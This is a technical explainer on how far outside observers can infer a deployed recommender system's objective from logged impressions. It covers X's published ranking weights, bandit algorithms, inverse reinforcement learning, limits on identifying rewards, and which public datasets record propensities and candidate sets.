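# Inferring the objectives of deployed recommender systems from logged interaction data

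## What a recommender optimises and what its logs record

A recommender system is software that selects, from a large stock of posts, videos, songs or products, the few that a particular person will see. Social feeds, video platforms, shops and news sites all use them. Companies tune each system to raise some quantity they can measure, such as clicks, watch time or revenue, but outsiders rarely know which quantity or mixture of quantities it is. Outsiders can sometimes get a log of what the system showed, to whom and when. Research on how much these logs reveal draws on two branches of machine learning, bandit theory and inverse reinforcement learning, and distinguishes two roles. The *learner* is the recommendation algorithm, which adjusts its choices based on the feedback it receives. The *observer* is the person or program that watches those choices and tries to infer the learner's objective.

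### One recommendation from start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so a single post on that feed makes a convenient example. The notes to its May release describe the process (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a *candidate set* of posts it could show at that moment. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across the platform. For that search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) puts the candidate set at roughly 1,500 posts in the 2023 version of the system, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts it at about 1,700 in the 2025 version. Filters then remove duplicates,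 old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account.

A neural network takes what is left and estimates, for each post, the probability of fifteen different responses. Most are welcome ones like a like, a reply, a repost or a pause to read. A few are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

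score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Unwelcome responses carry negative weights. Li and Gao report that in 2023 X weighted a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5, and that X had cut the weight of a reply to 5.0 in the version it published in August 2026.

A made-up pair of posts shows how such a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the network predicts a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply for post A, and 30%, 2% and 0.1% for post B. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.205 and B about 0.184, so A ranks higher. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 while the other two weights and all the predictions stay the same, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.175, so B ranks higher.

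X then applies business rules that lower the scores of posts by authors who already appear in the feed and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the 2025 code, the adjustment for accounts the user doesn't follow multiplies the score by 0.75 by default, though Bekavac and Mayer note that the live system may override this figure. The system sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, checks them a final time for spam and violence, and mixes in advertisements. Whether the user likes a post or scrolls past it, the response can be added to the engagement history that the network uses at the next request. In a system that keeps training, the response can also change predictions for other people.

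An *action log* records the last step of this chain. It has one line per *impression*, a single showing of one item to one user, and sometimes includes the user's response. Some logs also include the candidate set or the *propensity*, the probability with which the system picked the item it showed. Public datasets differ considerably in which of these they include.

Logs are useful because few platforms publish their code, and published code has gaps. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release left out. X filled one large gap on 13 August 2026, when it added its working ranking weights. In the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) noted that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Outsiders still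 cannot confirm from a repository that the disclosed code is the code that runs.

### Four things called the objective

A recommender's "objective" may mean the company's aim, the measured reward, the learner's estimate of that reward, or the rule that finally orders the feed, and these can easily differ.

The company's aim is whatever its managers hope to get from the feed, perhaps profit, growth or influence. Software can't raise any of these directly, so engineers choose a measurable stand-in. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from TikTok, which judged a new component for fetching candidates by A/B testing, a method that compares results between groups of users given different versions of a product. Engagement with the category of content the component serves rose by about 4.1%, while general engagement rose by about 0.01%. Whether this is a large success or almost nothing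 depends on which measure is closer to TikTok's aim, and we can't tell that from the figures.

The measured reward is the number the learner receives after a choice. In a simple system it might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. X's design has no such single number, because the network predicts each response separately. The nearest equivalent is the weighted total of the responses the user actually made. Li and Gao distinguish predicting responses, which is forecasting, from deciding how much a reply is worth against a like, which is a judgement the platform makes.

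The learner's current estimate is its prediction of each item's reward, based on the feedback so far. It can be badly wrong, especially for items that few people have seen. The final ranking rule turns these estimates into a feed and includes the penalty for repeated authors, the discount on posts from strangers and the filters. As a result, the post with the highest estimated reward may not appear first.

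An action log is the most direct evidence about the ranking rule, since the rule produced the choices. An observer who can allow for the discounts and filters can then infer the estimates. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, call these estimates the learner's beliefs, and argue that without further information they are the only reward-related quantities that can be inferred from its actions. The observer can infer the measured reward to the extent that experience has brought the estimates close to it. Identifying the company's aim requires a further inference. An observer might find convincing evidence in a log that a system pursues watch time and still not know whether the company values contented viewers or more room for advertisements.

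The ranking rule may also change during the period a log covers. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, lists five successive values for the weight on "not interested" between August and December 2026. They go from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight on a like was 0.708 at the end of that period. This is weak evidence because it is one user's tally, but if it is right, a log covering those months mixes data from five ranking rules, and an analysis that assumes one constant objective would fit none of them exactly.

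### How a bandit algorithm learns

Bandit theory studies the chain in its simplest form. A *bandit* is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks one option and sees the reward of that option only. The options are called *arms*, after the arms of slot machines, and here an arm is usually an item to recommend. The system can learn about an item only by showing it. If it always shows the item that looks best so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying everything, it wastes impressions on items that are probably poor. Showing uncertain items to learn about them is *exploration*, and showing the item that currently looks best is *exploitation*.

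*Regret* is the reward a learner loses by not always picking the best arm. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, write it as a sum over the inferior arms. Each arm contributes its *reward gap*, the difference between its average reward and the best arm's, multiplied by the number of times the learner picked it. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

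Suppose a learner chooses among three videos, on cooking, news and football, and its reward is the share of the video that the user watches. *Upper confidence bound* algorithms, a well-known family, score each item by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward so far, then show the item with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as the item is shown more often. In this example it is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the item has appeared. (Guo and colleagues use a larger bonus, √(2 log T / n) for a run of T rounds.) The learner starts by showing each video once.

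| Round | Cooking score | News score | Football score | Shown | Share watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | Cooking | 0.6 |
| 2 | – | – | – | News | 0.5 |
| 3 | – | – | – | Football | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.10 | Cooking | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 1.10 | News | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.10 | Cooking | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.10 | News | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.10 | Football | 0.1 |

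Football did badly in round 3 but is chosen again in round 8, because the estimates for the other two have become more certain and their bonuses have shrunk, while football's average and bonus are unchanged. After it fails again, football's score falls to 0.81 and the learner returns to cooking in round 9. If the true averages are 0.5 for cooking, 0.4 for news and 0.1 for football, the regret over the eight rounds is 3 × 0.1 for news plus 2 × 0.4 for football, or 1.1.

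*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores by random sampling instead of by adding a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each item's average reward, which is narrower the more evidence it has. Each round it draws one random value from every distribution, shows the item with the highest draw, and updates that item's distribution. Football would appear now and then because its wide distribution occasionally produces the highest draw. Petriconi and colleagues stress that the probability of the learner showing an item equals the probability, given the learner's evidence, that the item is the best one. How often a Thompson sampler shows each item therefore carries information about its estimates of which item is best. An upper confidence bound algorithm with the same history makes the same choice every time (ties aside), so the information is in the order and timing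 of its choices.

A *contextual bandit* also sees features of the user and the items before it chooses. Instead of one average for football, it might learn how much reward to expect from showing a sports video on a Saturday evening to someone who follows a club. This is closer to what platforms run, but it is still a simplification. X fills many positions at once and can explore through a special rule. By Mick's reading, the system may show strangers a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers, placing it around sixteenth in the feed.

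### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Bandits are a special case of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in a series of situations, and its actions affect which situation comes next. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*).

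The word "optimal" narrowed the problem. Two years earlier, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) had asked more broadly, as Guo and colleagues recall, whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Much of the later literature assumed an agent that had already learned to act well. For a bandit, that is the least helpful stage at which to start observing. Once a bandit has settled on cooking videos, it keeps showing them, and an observer can infer from the log that the other videos are worse but not by how much.

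An observer who knows the scoring rule and the column of choices, but none of the viewing figures, can infer more from choices made during learning, as the table shows. In round 7 the learner chose news, with a bonus of 0.71, over football, with a bonus of 1, so its average for news must have been at least 0.29 higher. In round 8 it chose football, still with a bonus of 1, over news, whose bonus had dropped to 0.58, so the difference was then at most 0.42. If the average for news barely moved between the two rounds, the observer can infer that the estimated gap was between 0.29 and 0.42, a range that contains the actual figure of 0.30.

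This is the *inverse bandit problem*: estimating a learner's rewards, or its beliefs about them, from its choices alone. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) gave an early definition, with a person as the learner and a robot as the observer. It also showed what goes wrong when the observer mistakes a learner for an expert who makes occasional random errors. A learner's mistakes don't average out as random errors do, because an unlucky early result can put it off a good option, and it then gathers no evidence that would correct the mistake. In one of the paper's cases, a robot that copies the person's most frequent choice can leave both of them permanently stuck on the wrong option.

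*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Russell co-wrote, proves that an observer who assumes only that the learner has low regret is guaranteed to identify the best action but nothing more. The bracket above, by contrast, depended on knowing the algorithm.

### The platform's reward and the user's

Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate their problem with a film recommender that observes a user who is still discovering which films they like. The recommender is also the observer in most work that combines inverse reinforcement learning with recommendation. The mathematics carries over readily to the opposite problem, inferring the recommender's own objective, so the two are easy to confuse.

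*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2017) treats the user as the agent and the interactive system as the environment. The paper infers separate reward functions for adults and children from 4,694 usable sessions (3,559 adult and 1,135 child) logged at an archaeological museum where visitors chose among objects on eight topics. Food had the highest weight in both groups, while architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children. These reward functions describe the visitors and don't show what the museum designed its displays to achieve.

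The same group (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2019) then used the inferred reward to redesign the system in *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*. They first recovered the user's reward from the log. They then swapped the roles, making the system the agent and the user its environment, and searched for the system behaviour that earned the most of that reward. They tested the method on simulated users. After the swap, the system has an objective that the researchers gave it. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) states the premise behind this choice, that a system and its users always share the goal of giving users the best experience.

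That premise is reasonable for designing a helpful system but poor for investigating one already in use, because it assumes what the investigation is trying to find out. Li and Gao cite a 2025 audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that X's timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. Watching a football clip to the end is evidence about the user, while the system's decision to show that clip instead of something else is evidence about the platform.

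Two questions about the platform remain, and they need different evidence: how much reward the system attaches to each item, and what that reward measures. The eight choices in the table partly answer the first question for news and football. An observer who saw only those choices could not answer the second, because the system would have made the same choices if the last column had contained scaled advertising revenue instead of the share of a video watched.

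## What an action log can and cannot reveal in principle

An observer can recover a system's rewards in more or less detail. In the three-video example, the true average rewards are 0.5 for cooking, 0.4 for news and 0.1 for football. The best item, cooking, is the easiest to recover. The order of all three is harder, and the gaps between their rewards (news is 0.1 behind cooking and football is 0.4 behind) are harder still. The full reward, meaning the three numbers themselves, is the hardest. How much an observer can recover depends mostly on how the system explores and what the observer can safely assume about it, and less on the length of the log.

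### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

A log of choices alone cannot reveal the actual values of the rewards. Suppose three videos with rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 each earned exactly 10 points more. An upper confidence bound algorithm would compute scores 10 points higher for all three and show the same video as before. A Thompson sampler whose estimates all rose by 10 would also behave as before, because the highest draw would still be the highest. No analysis of the choices can therefore distinguish the original rewards from the higher ones. Guo and colleagues solve this by telling the observer the best item's average reward. They also point out that one could estimate the gaps between rewards instead, which the extra 10 points don't affect. The gaps are enough for most questions about a platform. If the system can also show nothing, and showing nothing earns a known reward of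 zero, each video's reward equals its gap from that option.

Doubling every reward also leaves the action log unchanged in some systems. A learner that always picked the best item would make the same choices, but an upper confidence bound algorithm with a fixed bonus would not, because the gaps between rewards would be larger relative to the bonus. An observer who knows the size of the bonus can therefore work out the scale of the rewards. Without that information, Guo and colleagues note, their method recovers the gaps only up to a common scale, which still supports a claim such as "football is four times as far behind as news". Other work fixes the scale by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for instance, considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to one.

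The ambiguity grows when a choice affects later situations. For example, a reward might add a point whenever a user becomes keen to keep watching and subtract it when the keenness ends. Over a whole session these changes cancel, so the best behaviour is the same with or without them. Researchers call such a change *potential shaping*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for agents with some built-in randomness, that behaviour in one fixed environment identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and does not determine the rewards of actions the agent never takes.

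### Systems that have settled on one item

Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their main negative result on a simple log in which the learner shows item 1 in every round. This log shows only that no other item is better, so very different rewards can explain it. Item 1 may be worth 1 and everything else 0, or all the items may be worth the same, in which case the learner has no reason to switch. Any estimate the observer gives must be wrong by at least half the distance between these two rewards in one of the two cases. More rounds of item 1 don't help, so the observer's total error grows in proportion to the length of the log.

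Real learners approach this extreme as they improve. Petriconi and colleagues observe that once a learner almost always plays one arm, many sets of internal gaps would produce practically the same behaviour.

### How often the system must show an item

Guo and colleagues put a number on how much exploration an observer needs. Let n be the number of times, on average, that the learner shows a particular inferior item over the whole log. Their theorem covers rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as a click or no click, with averages between 0.25 and 0.75. For any such problem and any learning algorithm, there is a second, similar problem such that every estimation method has an expected error, in the worse of the two, of at least

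(1/16) × the smaller of 1 and 1/√n

The limit applies even to an observer who knows the algorithm and the best item's average reward. The theorem has to compare two problems because a method that always returns 0.4 makes no error when the true value is 0.4.

A hundred tosses of a coin can't reliably distinguish a 50% chance of heads from a 55% chance. Showing an item a hundred times leaves a learner with much the same uncertainty about it, and data on other items doesn't help. An observer who sees only the learner's choices can't infer more about the item than the learner could from its own data.

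For 100 showings, the formula gives a seemingly harmless error of at least 0.006, but this lower bound falls slowly for poor items because good learners show them less and less often. In the standard algorithms, the number of showings n grows in proportion to log T / Δ², where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the item's reward gap. Lengthening a log from 10,000 to 100 million rounds only doubles n, since 100 million is 10,000 squared, and the lower bound falls by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The figures below assume natural logarithms and a constant of proportionality of 1.

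| | 10,000 rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Showings of an item with a gap of 0.1 | 921 | 1,842 |
| Lower bound on the error | 0.0021 | 0.0015 |
| Showings of an item with a gap of 0.4 | 58 | 115 |
| Lower bound on the error | 0.0082 | 0.0058 |

The bound is four times as high for the worse item because the learner abandons it sooner. As a share of the gap, both bounds start at about 2.1% and end at about 1.5%. Practical estimators will do worse than the bound, but these percentages are small, and the result does not rule out recovering the gaps. The theorem does imply that waiting for a longer log is a poor strategy. An observer would gain far more from a system that explored more. If n grew with the square root of T, the same lengthening of the log would multiply the showings by 100 and cut the bound tenfold. The extra exploration would reduce the platform's reward. For two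 arms, Guo and colleagues show that the smallest achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the learner's regret.

### Exploration that carries no information

Many showings are necessary but not sufficient for estimating a gap. Guo and colleagues give the example of *explore-then-commit*, an algorithm that picks at random for a fixed period and then sticks with whatever has done best. Over a million rounds, it might show the three videos at random for the first 10,000 and a single video for the other 990,000. Its regret is small relative to the length of the run, and each video gets more than 3,000 showings, enough to bring the lower bound down to about 0.001. Yet an observer of the choices can't estimate the gaps at all, because the random choices don't depend on the rewards and the final choice shows only which video did best. The log would look the same whether football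 was 0.4 behind cooking or 0.2. A company that runs a fixed-length A/B test and then gives everyone the winning version follows the same pattern.

A gap leaves a trace only if the learner adjusts how much it explores an item to what the item earns. Standard algorithms do this, and with them the number of showings is tempting evidence. Guo and colleagues accept that sorting items by how often the learner picked them recovers their order. It seems natural to go one step further and turn the relation between n and Δ around, estimating each gap as

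C × √(log T / n)

for some constant C. Unfortunately the right constant differs from item to item, and the general theory gives only a range for it. Suppose the learner shows news 2 log T / Δ² times while the observer, using C = 1, assumes log T / Δ². The observer then estimates the gap at 0.071 instead of 0.1. Because n grows in step with log T, the ratio under the root never changes, and the estimate is still 0.071 after 100 million rounds. Statisticians call an estimator *inconsistent* when more data doesn't remove its error. Guo and colleagues' own estimators avoid the problem by using the algorithm's exact rule and the moment at which it last turned away from each item.

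### Knowing only that regret vanishes

Outsiders seldom know a platform's algorithm and may be willing to assume only that its average regret vanishes over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a short proof that the observer can still find the best item under this assumption. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the observer predicts that the item the learner showed in the previous round is worth 1 and that everything else is worth 0. Anyone who acted on these predictions would copy the learner one round late. They would lose what the learner loses, plus at most 1 for the first round, when there is nothing to copy. In the eight-round example with the three videos, the learner's regret was 1.1. A copier who happened to open with football would lose 0.4 in the first round and 0.7 over the next seven, which also comes to 1.1.

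An observer who wants a single answer can name the item the learner showed most often. With ten items, that item accounts for at least a tenth of the rounds, so total regret would be large if its expected reward were far below the best item's. If the log covers a million rounds and total regret is at most 5,000, the most-shown item's expected reward is within 0.05 of the best item's.

Low regret alone doesn't let an observer infer anything beyond the best item. A learner that shows the best item from the first round has no regret, and its log is the uninformative one in which item 1 appears every time. The observer can't recover even the order of the remaining items. This is compatible with the more hopeful results of Guo and colleagues, who assume a particular algorithm and so exclude a learner that starts with the best item through luck or prior information. Evidence that a recommender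 performs well doesn't, by itself, support any claim about the size of the difference in value between two items.

### Learners that never stop choosing inferior items

An action log reveals different information if the learner gives every item some chance of being picked, and that chance depends smoothly on reward. In the *Boltzmann* model, the chance of picking item a is proportional to exp(β × reward of a), where β sets how strongly the choices respond to reward. When β is zero, the learner picks at random, and when β is very high, it almost always picks the best item. With β = 5 and the true rewards of the three videos, the learner shows cooking 57.4% of the time, news 34.8% and football 7.8%.

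Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a learner that applies this formula to its current estimates. They assume that the estimates approach the true rewards fast enough for the total estimation error to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Since β stays fixed, the learner keeps showing football even when its estimates are exact, and these continued appearances make football's reward measurable. The learner loses about 0.07 of reward per round indefinitely, or 13% of the reward from showing only cooking, so it isn't a low-regret learner.

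The observer's method is simple averaging. Count how often each item appeared, treat the shares as if they were the learner's final probabilities, and solve the Boltzmann formula backwards:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (log of a's share − average log share of all items) + a constant

Suppose 1,000 impressions contain 574 of cooking, 348 of news and 78 of football. With the constant set to zero, the estimated rewards are 0.166, 0.066 and −0.233. Cooking is therefore 0.10 above news and 0.40 above football, which are the correct gaps. Choices don't determine the constant, so the paper fixes it by requiring the rewards to add up to a set total. The observer must also know β, because the choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward. Someone who assumed β was 10 instead of 5 would estimate gaps half as large.

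The proof splits the observer's error into two parts. The first is the chance difference between each action's share of the log and the learner's average probability of choosing it. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result on sums of random steps, limits this difference to roughly 1/√t after t rounds. The second part comes from the learner's early mistakes, which distort the average. But a small error in estimated reward causes only a small error in probability, and the early rounds count for less as the log grows.

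The observer then has to convert probabilities back into rewards by taking logarithms, a step that is sensitive to errors when some items are rare. It can multiply an error in the probabilities by up to 2/(βκ), where κ is the smallest probability of any item, whether measured from the log or calculated from the true rewards. In the example the multiplier is about 5. A sharper learner's rewards are again harder to infer. If β were 20, the learner would show football about three times in 10,000 impressions, and the multiplier would be close to 340.

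If κ doesn't shrink and the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so the average error per round goes to zero. The guarantee applies only after every item has appeared at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that it may not be useful when there are very many options, as there usually are on a video platform.

Both positive results extend to learners that face several situations. The observer either copies the learner's last choice in the same situation or averages its choices separately for each situation. Averaging then recovers an action's value including the rewards it leads to later, not just its immediate reward. The observer learns nothing about situations the learner never enters.

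The paper leaves open two conjectures about the more modest aim of matching the choice probabilities that the true rewards imply. The mismatch is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For K items in a single situation, the conjecture is that some method can keep the total mismatch below a constant times β√(KT). For several situations, the conjectured limit is β√T multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of situations and items. Neither limit contains κ. If the conjectures hold, an observer could forecast a system's behaviour well without determining the rewards of items it rarely shows. Proving them would also guarantee, by a result already in the paper, that the observer can find this learner's best item. It is also unsettled whether the theory extends without complications to rewards that vary by chance, as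 clicks and viewing times do.

### Reporting a set of objectives

When the evidence fits more than one reward, an observer can report all the rewards that fit, which is called *partial identification*. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these rewards the feasible set. Each piece of evidence rules out some candidates, and the feasible set contains those that remain.

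The formulas in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) show that the size of the set of objectives consistent with a log depends heavily on the assumed model of behaviour. If the agent acts optimally, an action it never takes may be worse by any amount than the one it chose. If it follows a Boltzmann-type rule, the observed probabilities determine the differences in value between actions, and only one number per situation remains free.

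An example from Lazzati and Metelli shows why it matters to report the whole feasible set of rewards. They simulated a person called Alice who assigns different values to three objects on a three-lane road, and asked how strongly she preferred a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence narrowed the possible answers to a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Most existing methods select an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, which could produce an error as large as 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli report the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The range is more useful than the midpoint, though, because it includes zero. The evidence therefore doesn't establish even which policy Alice prefers, which a reader couldn't tell from 0.20 alone.

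With a deployed system, the observer doesn't know how well the learner performs either. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) treats the learner's regret as a second unknown. To estimate what a click was worth to advertisers on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, it computes every pair of click value and regret consistent with their bids. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes the shape of this set of pairs. Each alternative bid rules out the pairs under which the advertiser would have gained more than the assumed regret by using that bid throughout. On a graph of value against regret, a straight line separates the pairs that each bid rules out from the rest, and the pairs that no bid rules out form a convex set.

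The same method could apply to a recommender with a mixed objective. Suppose a system maximises minutes watched plus w times advertising revenue in cents, and the observer wants to know w. The log shows an average of 5 minutes and 2 cents per impression. Always showing news would have earned 5.5 minutes and 1 cent, and always showing shopping clips would have earned 4 minutes and 2.5 cents. If the system's regret per impression is at most r, the news comparison implies that w is at least 0.5 − r, and the shopping comparison implies that it is at most 2 + 2r. With no regret, w lies between 0.5 and 2. A regret of up to 0.2 widens the range to between 0.3 and 2.4. In both cases the observer can rule out watch time as the system's only objective, since w = 0 would imply a regret of at least half a minute per impression.

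A set of this kind is only as reliable as the limit on regret used to define it. Nekipelov and colleagues examined nine busy advertising accounts over a week. For about 30% of the listings, some click value explained the bids with almost no regret. For the others, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. The researchers had no record of the true click values to check their estimates against.

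Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested regret-based estimation in simulated auctions with 120 people whose values they had assigned. Choosing the value that implied the least regret was at least as accurate as older methods that assume bidders have reached an equilibrium. However, the players with the lowest values persistently overbid and lost more than half of what they could have earned, and every method estimated their values badly. An analyst who assumed that these players had low regret would have ruled out their true values.

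An investigator can sometimes reach a verdict without choosing one objective from the set consistent with the log. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes an audit of pricing algorithms in which the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs. The auditor calculates regret using the cost most favourable to the seller, and fails the algorithm if its regret is still too high.

All these calculations require the observer to know what the alternatives would have earned. In an auction, the observer can work this out from the rules and the other bids. A recommender's log usually lacks this information, because nobody knows how long a viewer would have watched a video that the system never showed them. Hartline notes that the observer can still estimate the set if the learner explores enough and the observer has the probabilities it used to explore. In a recommender's log, these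 probabilities are the propensities, which many platforms don't record or don't release.

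## Choosing a public dataset and checking what it records

Estimating what a system's alternatives would have earned takes more information than most public datasets contain. Companies and researchers usually release recommendation data to help others build better recommenders, and a list of what people liked is often enough for that. Inferring a system's objective requires knowing what the system showed, what else it could have shown and how it chose. The eight checks in the table below test whether a dataset records this information. They are worth making before fitting any model, because each gap can make a false objective look convincing.

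### Three public datasets

The Open Bandit Dataset comes from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion shopping site. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes a seven-day experiment in November 2019, with separate campaigns for men's items, women's items and all items. For each impression, the site chose at random between two policies. One picked three items uniformly at random. The other, a Thompson sampler with clicks as its reward, picked the three items with the highest draws. The log contains 24.0 million impressions from the sampler and 2.7 million from the random policy. In the all-items campaign, users clicked on 0.50% of the sampler's choices and 0.35% of the random ones.

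KuaiRand comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. From 22 April to 8 May 2022, the app occasionally replaced one video in a user's recommended list with a random one from a pool of 7,583 (Gao, Li and colleagues, *KuaiRand*, 2022). The full version, KuaiRand-27K, holds 1.19 million of these insertions and 322 million normal recommendations to the same 27,285 users. It records twelve kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

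MovieLens is widely used but is the least suitable of the three datasets. MovieLens-1M contains about a million film ratings from users but doesn't record which films the site recommended, so it provides no evidence about a real recommender's objective. Researchers can still run simulated learners on it.

| Check | Open Bandit | KuaiRand-27K | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 26.7 million | 323 million | None, only ratings |
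| Candidate set | 80, 34 or 46 items, depending on the campaign | Random insertions only | No |
| Propensities | For each item and position | No | No |
| Screen position | Three positions | No | No |
| Time stamps | Yes, over 7 days | Yes, over a month | Time of rating |
| Dates of policy updates | No, but propensities may reveal them | No | No |
| Random slice | 2.7 million impressions | 1.19 million insertions | No |
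| Features the system saw | The sampler used only clicks on each item | Uncertain | No |

Open Bandit is the better choice for a method that needs propensities or a known algorithm. KuaiRand is closer to a modern feed and lets an observer measure how users respond to videos the app didn't select for them, but it lacks most of the information needed to reconstruct the app's own choices.

### Impressions, candidate sets and hidden filters

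A log of clicks mixes the system's choices with the users'. Suppose a system shows cooking and football videos 500 times each, and users click on 10% of the cooking videos and 2% of the football videos. A log that records only clicks would have 50 rows for cooking and 10 for football. An observer who treats each row as a choice by the system would infer that the system favours cooking five to one, when it shows both equally often.

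Even a log of impressions can mislead if rows are missing. KuaiRand-Pure, a smaller version of KuaiRand, keeps only recommendations of videos in the random pool. It contains 1.4 million of the 322 million normal recommendations, or about one in 224. The system therefore appears to have shown only 7,551 different videos, when it showed 32 million. Gao and colleagues recommend the full version for work that depends on the order of events.

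Even the full version leaves out most of the more than 200,000 users the researchers started with, because they kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos. Since every list had the same chance of having a random video inserted, this rule favours heavy users. Those who remained received an average of about 11,800 normal recommendations each in a month, and the app may well treat occasional users differently.

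Without the candidate sets, an observer can mistake a filter for a preference. For example, a learner might follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 5 and assign equal reward to cooking and football videos, while a licensing rule removes football from 80% of requests. Of 1,000 requests, 800 can only produce cooking videos and the other 200 split evenly, so the log contains 900 cooking videos and 100 football videos. An observer who assumes both were always available would calculate a reward gap of (1/5) × log 9, or 0.44, when the true gap is zero. With the candidate sets, the observer could use only the 200 requests where both were available and get the right answer.

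Some filters serve a company's aims, for example by removing links to a competitor. These filters are evidence about the company, but not about the reward the learner is trained on.

In Open Bandit, every item in a campaign had some chance of appearing under either policy, so no filter removed an item altogether. KuaiRand doesn't record which videos the app considered for its normal recommendations.

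### Competition between retrieval routes

Large systems often assemble the candidate set from several searches, or *retrieval routes*, that run in parallel. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a nine-route system from a published design and investigated why particular items did or didn't appear. Each route returns a list of up to 200 items. In one version, a fusion step gives an item points for every list it is on, with more points for a higher place. The 200 items with the most points go to a ranking model, which selects ten to display.

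For one user in MovieLens-1M, seven routes nominated *Mary Poppins*, but the ranking model put it 15th, outside the final ten. Switching off SimpleX-I2I, a route that hadn't nominated the film, didn't change its rank. The researchers then turned SimpleX-I2I back on and switched off three other routes, and the film still didn't reach the final ten. When they switched off SimpleX-I2I as well, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been adding points to competing films, and without those points *Mary Poppins* got back into the 200 candidates. The ranking model and the user's history stayed the same throughout, so the film rose from 15th to sixth because the films it competed against had changed.

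An observer with an action log would see only that the film was missing, and might conclude that the system expected this user to dislike it. Even an insider who switched off one route at a time would usually miss the cause. Across 258,809 cases from three datasets, Li and colleagues found that this test identified between 0.36% and 7.45% of the responsible components found by a search over combinations.

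They also compared different ways of merging the routes. Some pairs of designs disagreed on at most 2.39% of outcomes, so their action logs would be almost identical. Yet when both designs excluded the same item, 21% to 54% of the routes responsible under either design were responsible under only one. These figures come from a reconstruction, and a live platform's could be quite different, but they show that a log of final choices may contain very little information about which part of a system produced them.

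### Propensities and screen position

Propensities help an observer estimate how many clicks a different policy would have received. If the system showed an item with probability 0.05, the observer counts each click on it 20 times to make up for the 19 times in 20 that the system showed something else. Without propensities, the observer has to fit a model that predicts clicks, which may be inaccurate for items the system rarely showed.

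*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a public sample of about 10,000 Open Bandit impressions. The model-based method gave a narrow 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474% for the Thompson sampler's click rate, which excluded the known true rate of 0.420%. The intervals that used propensities included the true rate, but they were about 0.8 percentage points wide, almost twice the rate itself, because 10,000 impressions were too few for a precise estimate.

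A simple Thompson sampler chooses each item with the probability it currently assigns to that item being best, so its logged propensities give the observer those probabilities. This is only approximately true of Open Bandit, because its sampler fills three positions at once. Saito and colleagues calculated the logged probabilities for each item and position by simulating the sampler with its stored settings. They also mention an older advertising log from Criteo that has about 103 million impressions and includes propensities, but it comes from a single policy whose code Criteo didn't release.

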